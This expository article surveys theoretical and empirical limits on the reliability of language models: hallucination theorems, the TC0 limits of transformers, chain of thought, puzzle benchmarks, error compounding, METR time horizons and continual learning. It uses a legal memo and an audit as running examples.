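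A small change makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. If we define the correct answer to each question to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, model 5 is wrong about question 5 and every later question.

Xu and colleagues' argument is valid, but it defines the correct answers as ones that differ from the models' answers. The same method would show that a pocket calculator hallucinates, by defining the correct answer to 2 + 3 as something other than 5. Whether a court decided *Harrow* doesn't depend on what any model answered. Xu and colleagues also count a model as hallucinating if it fails on even one input, so their definition doesn't distinguish a model that makes one error in a billion answers from one that is always wrong.

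The paper acknowledges several limits. The theorem covers models that learn only from pairs of questions and answers, so it doesn't apply to a model that gets further information from a database. A model can also avoid hallucinating by never answering. Finally, the theorem doesn't explain errors on problems well within a model's computing power, and most errors in a legal memo are presumably of this kind.

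The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to language models, so it would also apply to a human expert if a program could in principle reproduce the expert's answers. Xu and colleagues still want humans to keep control of safety-critical decisions, but for a separate reason: they think these decisions require values and judgment that are hard to compute.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still make errors very rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, there are infinitely many questions it gets wrong, but users see an error only about once in a million questions.

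They also prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even when the diagonal argument holds. Their proof uses a program that memorizes answers and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are more than 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings of letters and spaces, so nobody could build such a system for ordinary questions. The result is a good reply to the diagonal argument, but it doesn't solve the problem of finite data.

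*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the diagonal argument and adds several others. Its proof that each model fails infinitely often contains a mistake. The proof assigns question *k* to the model whose number is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1, but that remainder is always *k*, so each model is guaranteed to fail on only one question. Xu and colleagues' proof of the same claim doesn't have this problem.

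Another of their arguments relies on the fact that no single program can always tell whether another program will ever stop running. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong infinitely often. If it made only a finite number of mistakes, a lookup table could correct them, and the result would be a program that is always right, which is impossible. Mohsin and colleagues point out that users ask whether a loop in their code will end. But plenty of loops are easy to analyze, human programmers have no general method either, and a model that can answer "I can't tell" doesn't have to be wrong.

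They also argue that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. People can't either, which is one reason professions keep reference books. The argument doesn't establish how many facts a particular job requires, or how often a model of a given size will lack one of them.

### Avoiding errors by producing less

A model could avoid inventing cases by citing only a few it knows well. Theorists call this a trade-off between validity (producing only correct outputs) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of correct outputs).

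Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use a game to study whether an algorithm can learn to avoid errors from valid examples alone. An adversary chooses a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a list of candidates that may be infinite, then reveals the valid strings one at a time. The algorithm never sees an invalid string and is never told when it makes a mistake. They prove that it can still reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that identifying the chosen language is generally impossible. The algorithm succeeds by retreating to narrower and narrower sets of strings, so it may end up producing only a small part of the language.

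Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of candidate languages, no algorithm in a large class that includes next-token predictors can learn from valid examples alone to generate only valid text and still cover the full range of valid text.

Suppose a court's case numbers include either every whole number or every whole number except one. A model that has seen only real case numbers can't tell whether 5,017 is missing because no such case exists or because it hasn't come up yet. If the model cites 5,017, it may invent a case, and if it doesn't, it may leave out a real one. More examples might include 5,017, but there will always be other numbers the model hasn't seen. A single correction stating that 5,017 doesn't exist would be enough to establish that every other number does.

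Kalavasis and colleagues prove that an algorithm can achieve both validity and full breadth for any countable list of languages if it also sees invalid examples labeled as invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such examples. The impossibility result would apply equally to a person who saw only correct examples. It doesn't describe how human experts learn, because they also get corrections from teachers, colleagues and, in the case of lawyers, opposing counsel.

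The trade-off is also less severe when full breadth isn't required. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) finds the trade-off under every formal definition of breadth in earlier work, but *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors and still cover a positive fraction of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) is part of continuing work on how large that fraction can be.

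These theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of examples, so they don't give an error rate for any existing model. Expert work also rarely needs full breadth. The landlord memo needs a few relevant cases, and leaving out thousands of others does no harm unless one of them decides the dispute.

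## What can a transformer not compute, and does that limit reach expert work?

Finite text would limit any learner. Other theorems describe limits of the transformer itself, which would remain even if the prompt contained every fact the model needed. If those limits applied to steps that lawyers, auditors or engineers have to take, better data and better rewards would not be enough to make models reliable.

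### The same number of steps for every question

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does as much arithmetic on an easy prompt as on a hard one of the same length. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured this on a small Llama model. A 17-token prompt always took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. A longer prompt gets more operations, but they run largely in parallel, and the number of layers that have to run one after another stays the same.

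Complexity theorists compare this with a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

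Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that reads its prompt and answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits layer by layer. Attention averages over many tokens, and the circuit uses majority gates to compute that average. Because the number of layers is constant, the whole circuit has constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the model's numbers have limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model would use.

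Suppose an auditor has a list of thousands of shareholdings ("A owns part of F", "F owns part of K") and wants to know whether company A has an indirect stake in company Z. Theorists call this problem directed graph connectivity, and the answer can depend on a chain of any length. Most believe that the problem lies outside TC0, though nobody has proved it. If it does, no transformer can answer every such question immediately, however large its training set. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length.

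The result also applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so it doesn't prevent a deep model from following a chain of five or ten companies. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. Parallelism makes training on huge amounts of text affordable, so an architecture that avoids these limits might have to be slower to train.

### What a chain of thought adds

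The TC0 result doesn't cover models that use their own output as input, as they do when writing a chain of thought. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, so a thousand tokens of reasoning means a thousand passes in a row. For the ownership question, the model could write down each company it reaches and continue from there.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can simulate *T* steps of a Turing machine by writing *T* intermediate tokens. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In the paper's construction, each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time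 the head was there and looks up the symbol it wrote.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Anything that requires updating a fixed number of possible states while reading the input |
| About *n*² | Directed graph connectivity, such as the ownership question |
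| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

No fixed limit on the length of the reasoning is enough for every problem, either. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even a small increase in the allowed length, such as from *n*² to *n*^2.02 tokens, makes new problems solvable. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer can also carry out polynomial-time computations without writing out the extra steps, by running its layers repeatedly before producing a token.

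### What is the profession of John's mother?

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies a simpler operation, the composition of two functions. For example, a prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and the model has to give the profession of John's mother. To do so, it has to find the mother first and then look up her profession.

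They proved that a single attention layer can't do this reliably if there are too many people. A layer contains several attention heads, which each perform the attention operation separately. If there are *H* heads, each producing *d* numbers with *p* bits of precision, the layer must sometimes fail for *n* people when

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

The proof involves three imaginary people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send just "Helen", but Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier needs, so she has to send the whole list, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* bits. In an attention layer, the tokens about professions are in Faye's position. They affect the result only through a weighted sum and a total for each head, which together come to *H*(*d*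 + 1)*p* bits. If that is too few bits to describe the whole list, two different lists will produce the same message, and the layer will give a wrong answer for at least one of them.

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 66,048 bits, so the theorem starts to apply at a little over 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and randomly assigned mothers and professions, the layer gets at least 17% of the questions wrong.

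But real models have dozens of layers. One layer can attach "Helen" to the token "John", and the next can look up Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof no longer works in that case. They also note that the same argument applies to a prompt that lists famous people's birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?" Multi-layer models routinely answer questions like that, so the theorem is a poor guide to what they can do.

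A chain of thought also helps, because the model can write "John's mother is Helen" before looking for Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues prove that for a long chain of relations, such as someone's ancestry over many generations, a single layer needs a number of intermediate tokens that grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*, the number of people. Quadrupling the number of people would at least double this minimum, which is hardly prohibitive.

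For models with many layers, Peng and colleagues make a different argument, based on memory. One pass through a transformer needs only memory proportional to the logarithm of the prompt length. If standard conjectures are true, this is too little for problems such as following arbitrarily long chains of deductions. But it is enough when the chain is no longer than roughly that logarithm, which is about 17 for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. A lawyer who traces a rent clause in a lease to a definition, then to a schedule and an amendment, follows a chain of four.

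Models have failed on much smaller problems than these. Peng and colleagues mention a model that gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father, even though the prompt included the father's name and date of birth. The theorem can't explain that error, because two facts are far below the threshold. A different architecture wouldn't necessarily avoid the limit either, since *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for a single layer of a rival architecture, the state-space model.

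### The argument from the cost of one step

Sikka and Sikka draw a much stronger conclusion from the fixed amount of computation. They estimate that a step takes about *N*²·*d* operations for a prompt of *N* tokens, where *d* is the length of the vectors that represent the tokens. They argue that a model can't correctly carry out any task that requires more operations than this. Their theorem states that if a prompt contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*, the model will unavoidably hallucinate. They conclude that an AI agent couldn't reliably find the errors in another agent's work, because it would have the same limit.

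No machine can finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires, but a model writes many tokens, and each one gets its own round of computation. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing every string of *k* tokens drawn from a set of two. For *k* = 10, a model can write out all 1,024 strings one after another. Sikka and Sikka also say a model can't work out how many such strings there are, but the answer is simply 2^*k*.

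Matrix multiplication, another of their examples, takes fewer operations than one step. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain both matrices, so *N* is at least 2*n*² and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than *n*³. A model may still get the multiplication wrong, but counting operations doesn't prove that it will.

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result by Hartmanis and Stearns. The theorem shows that for any given time limit, some problems take longer to solve, but it doesn't identify which everyday tasks are among them. Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the computation, though a client would usually be happy with such an answer.

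They doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, escape the limit. One of their reasons is that each step still does the same bounded amount of computation. This overlooks what the steps can do together. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer writing *T* tokens can simulate *T* steps of a Turing machine. Their stronger reason is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. To verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative, a model would have to consider about 10¹⁷ routes.

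But a logistics planner wouldn't do it that way either. Dynamic programming, a standard method, needs roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. A model with access to a computer can write and run a program that uses this method. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model, so their argument has little force against agents that run code.

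### Apple's puzzles

Sikka and Sikka also cite an experiment by researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
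- In Checker Jumping, it has to swap *n* red checkers with *n* blue ones along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor can be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, it has to rearrange stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one. They had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

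On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both fell to zero accuracy on the hardest ones. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

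The number of moves didn't fully predict which puzzles the models would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. If so, that failure supports the finite-data explanation more than the architectural one.

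Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the three-person boat that the researchers used, so they had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Tower of Hanoi solutions grow so long that, at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks. One model stopped partway through, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution, several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

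Shojaee and colleagues then removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. Output length can't explain all of it. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, yet models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. Lawsen admits that most models failed well before reaching the output limit and suggests that they cut their answers short. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

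Newer models have shown the same pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. Those models are a generation behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the sizes at which accuracy drops have probably changed.

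Utsho and colleagues take a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also give a formula that predicts a sudden collapse for anyone who makes occasional mistakes, including a careful person who never checks for slips. If each move has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of a perfect Hanoi solution is about *p* raised to the number of moves. With *p* = 0.99, that is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten.

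*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides better evidence that the errors come from carrying out the steps. The researchers labeled ten disks in random order, so that a memorized solution wouldn't help, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing the disk to move. At each move, the model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. For move 12, which is 1100 in binary, that 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

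Dividing the work differently can prevent this. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method that gives the model only the current position of the disks and asks for one move and the resulting position, so the model never has to read a long history of its moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER, which also splits the task into very small steps and has several model calls vote on each one. MAKER solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It uses the same kind of model that fails after 40 moves, so its success would be impossible if transformers couldn't compute the moves.

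### Counting letters

Letter counting, which DeepSeek-V3 got wrong, is a much clearer case of a design fault. The number that identifies a token doesn't encode its spelling, so a model has to learn from its training text that "EEP" contains two Es and a P.

A model that miscounts letters may have no easy way to access them, so the error isn't mainly a matter of incentives. It also has nothing to do with TC0, since majority gates are good at counting and the theorems usually treat each character as a separate token, which real models don't. A model that took individual characters as input would avoid the problem, but its input would be several times longer and attention would need much more computation.

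Most models still use tokens, so they still have this fault, but they can easily work around it by spelling the word out first, as DeepSeek-R1 does, or by running a one-line program. A model that answers immediately can still make the error. That rarely matters in a legal memo, but it could matter in work with serial numbers or DNA sequences, where a single character can change the meaning.

### Which professional tasks are left?

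With enough intermediate text, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Checking whether *Harrow* exists takes a single search of a legal database, and working out which lease clause applies means following a short chain of references. The theorems don't rule out either task, so they can't explain the invented case. Blaming the architecture for it requires a different argument, such as Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer can't detect when it lacks the facts.

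Some professional problems probably can't be solved in polynomial time. Sikka and Sikka give the examples of finding the best schedule for an airline's crews, packing a warehouse as tightly as possible and checking every possible state of a large chip design. If the standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, no person or conventional computer has an efficient method that always works for these problems either. Professionals rely on specialized software and accept a good solution without proof that it is the best, and a model can do the same.

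The limits matter most for large, exact calculations that the model has to do without tools. If the auditor's list of shareholdings is 10,000 tokens long, a chain of thought of length *n*² would be about 100 million tokens long. A short program could search the same list in a fraction of a second.

Shojaee and colleagues defend excluding tools by comparing their test to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test understanding. They also doubt that a model that can't reliably follow simple steps could write complex code. Excluding tools makes sense for a test of unaided reasoning, but an accountant doesn't have to add up a ledger by hand. In Lawsen's test, the models only had to write a short program, which a computer could then run to carry out all 32,767 moves.

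## Do long tasks and fixed weights set a limit?

Professional projects can take days or weeks, so a model may be able to do every step and still fail at the project as a whole. Critics blame three features of current models: they write one token at a time, they can read only a limited amount of text at once, and their weights stay the same while people use them.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun (2024), a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument against writing token by token. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

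P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that this isn't fixable "without a major redesign". According to the news site PPC Land, LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025 and proposed another architecture, JEPA, which predicts abstract representations instead of tokens.

The same formula applies to larger steps, such as the moves in Tower of Hanoi. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for the longest task a model can complete. If each step is right with probability *p* and the whole task must succeed with probability *s*, the longest possible task is about ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

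| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Errors compound over many steps, which makes long tasks look hopeless, but it also means that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

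The algebra is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out, but it describes a real system only if errors are independent and unrecoverable. LeCun accepts that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

The assumption that nobody can repair an error matters more. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Then only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. A model can't erase a token, but it can write in its chain of thought that the last line was wrong and try again, or correct a file before sending it. Lawyers also write one word after another, and they rely on revising their drafts to produce usable contracts.

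So the outcome depends on how often models notice their mistakes. Models made some early progress on this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared about 30 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent with a similar number by a later agent. The later agent adapted much better to its mistakes, while the GPT-4 agent tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

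That paper came from METR, which tests agents on tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

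Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's first results fit a simple model with a constant hazard rate. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, where minutes measure how long a human would take. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens. We would expect this pattern if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them meant failing the whole task, so Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

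People seemed to do better on long tasks. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. The curve also combines people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

More recent figures fit a constant hazard less well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which would give about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the estimate was 35%. In March the corresponding rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring 23% gives 5%.

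Ord has since changed position and now concludes that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). That would help with long projects, because an agent that got through the first few hours would be less likely to fail in each later hour. But Zhao proves that METR's curves can't establish this decline.

Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy for an agent, with a 90% success rate, and the other half are hard, with a 10% success rate. The average is 50%. If the hazard is constant within each kind of task, the success rates for two-hour tasks are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. This is well above the 25% expected from a single half-life, even though the hazard never falls during any task.

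Running the same task several times provides better evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

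This seriously weakens the compounding argument as an explanation of current failures. Random slips should ruin some runs of nearly every long task. Instead, much of the variation in success is between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, which suggests missing skills or knowledge more than bad luck.

Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the hazard falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's original dataset, the results contradict a level or falling hazard, but only under assumptions the data can't confirm. In the newer dataset, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty, which could produce the same result. Settling the question would require observing the same task at several lengths.

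### Adding up a list of numbers

Sinha and colleagues did this with an artificial task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the necessary facts and the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

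Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. But without a chain of thought, even the best open model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no additional knowledge.

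The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors these answers contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, where a model learns to continue text in the way it began and so follows a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

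Self-conditioning violates LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, because one error makes later ones more likely. Making the models larger didn't help, but reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes.

Reasoning models could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same architecture, so the difference must come from R1's further training and the extra text it writes. This is strong evidence against LeCun's claim that only a major redesign could help, at least for tasks with clear steps.

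### Longer inputs and repeated edits

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. When a project no longer fits in the window, the agent has to drop earlier material, summarize it or fetch passages as it needs them. It may lose details in the process, such as the decision that a house has a blue door.

Performance can get worse well before the window is full, and the softmax function in attention may be one reason. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token. Its weight is then *e*¹⁰/(*e*¹⁰ + *N* − 1), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *N* is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the relevant one gets 96% of the weight. With 100,000 tokens, it gets only 18%, because the tiny weights of the other tokens add up.

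This is a simplified picture of a single attention head. Training can teach a model to widen the gap between the relevant score and the others, and each tenfold increase in length requires widening it by only about 2.3 points. So attention makes long inputs harder, but it doesn't set a length at which a model must fail.

The experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows that length alone reduces accuracy. Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, which rules out self-conditioning as the cause, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start.

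Editing is closer to what professionals do. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional domains, including coding, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of each document's content, and the other models did worse.

The damage came from occasional severe errors rather than a steady loss of 1.4% per interaction, which would have produced the same total. The models gave no sign of these errors and carried them into later versions. Suppose that in the fifth of 20 edits to a lease, an assistant drops the clause that lets the tenant leave early. The remaining 15 edits start from a lease without that clause, and nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

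LeCun's argument is strongest here, because people can't repair errors they haven't noticed. The input length may have contributed, but the 25% figure doesn't separate its effect from that of copying errors or misunderstood instructions. The figure also describes models from spring 2026, which newer ones have replaced. A user can reduce the risk by keeping the original and using ordinary software to list every change, though someone still has to decide which changes were intentional.

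### From one hour to 27

Agents have kept improving on longer tasks, which suggests that neither step-by-step writing nor finite context imposes a low ceiling. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

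Individual estimates are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

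The 50% threshold is also very lenient for professional work. No client would keep an accountant who got half their accounts wrong. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that readers can learn nothing about reliable performance from a chart with this threshold, and he considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI.

METR also reports the horizon at 80% success. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% figure comes from Marcus and the 80% figure from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

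| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | About 4 hours |

METR's original paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. At the current pace, the 80% horizon would reach 27 hours seven to nine months after the 50% horizon did.

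Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon much further. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, so 27 hours becomes about 23 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability.

Even the 80% figure is not a fully separate measurement, because METR (2026) fits a single two-parameter curve to all of a model's results. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and lower the estimated 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on easy tasks.

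The trend is still strong evidence against the compounding argument. Language models still write one token at a time, so if writing this way made the error rate constant, the horizon would not have grown. On the constant-hazard model, an increase from one hour to 27 means that fatal errors per hour of human work have become 27 times rarer. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and to programs that check the work. If he is right, much of the improvement comes from catching errors, which LeCun's formula leaves out.

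The trend is weaker evidence about whether finite context sets a limit. A 27-hour software task probably involves far more text than a one-hour task, so agents must be coping with longer inputs somehow. But METR chooses self-contained tasks, so its results are little evidence of how well agents would handle a lease that has gone through 20 rounds of edits.

### Can a model learn a job without changing its weights?

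A new associate at a law firm makes many mistakes in the first week and fewer after six months, because the associate remembers the partners' corrections. A model's weights don't change during a conversation. Critics argue that a model is therefore always like an associate in the first week, however capable it was when training ended. Researchers call the missing ability to keep learning from experience "continual learning".

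Models can learn some things without updating their weights. They can pick up a rule or a format from the text in their context, which is called in-context learning. For example, three of a firm's memos may be enough to teach a model the house style. The effect disappears when the examples leave the context, so many agents also write notes to memory files at the end of one session and read them at the start of the next.

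Fixed weights don't prevent this from working in principle. A computer's processor doesn't change when someone installs a new program, and a transformer can likewise follow new instructions from a file. The practical limits are more serious. Notes can record that a client dislikes long clauses, but it's harder to write down the judgment that comes from negotiating 50 leases. Notes also take up more of the context as they accumulate, and an incorrect one can mislead the model in every later session until someone deletes it.

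Developers could also keep training a model on each day's work. The transformer architecture allows this, so fixed weights are largely a choice about how to run a model. But training on new material can damage older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Confidential facts from one client's files could also turn up in another client's memo. A separate copy for every client would prevent this but cost more. The developer would also have to test the model again after each update.

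In 2026 the usual substitute is a new release. Anthropic, for instance, went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between July and November. A release can improve a model's general abilities, but it doesn't teach the model how a particular firm works.

METR's trend has little bearing on this argument because its tasks require little knowledge of a particular job. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project when they start. A 27-hour horizon therefore means work that would take a newcomer 27 hours. According to Naam, someone who knows the field may do the same task up to ten times faster.

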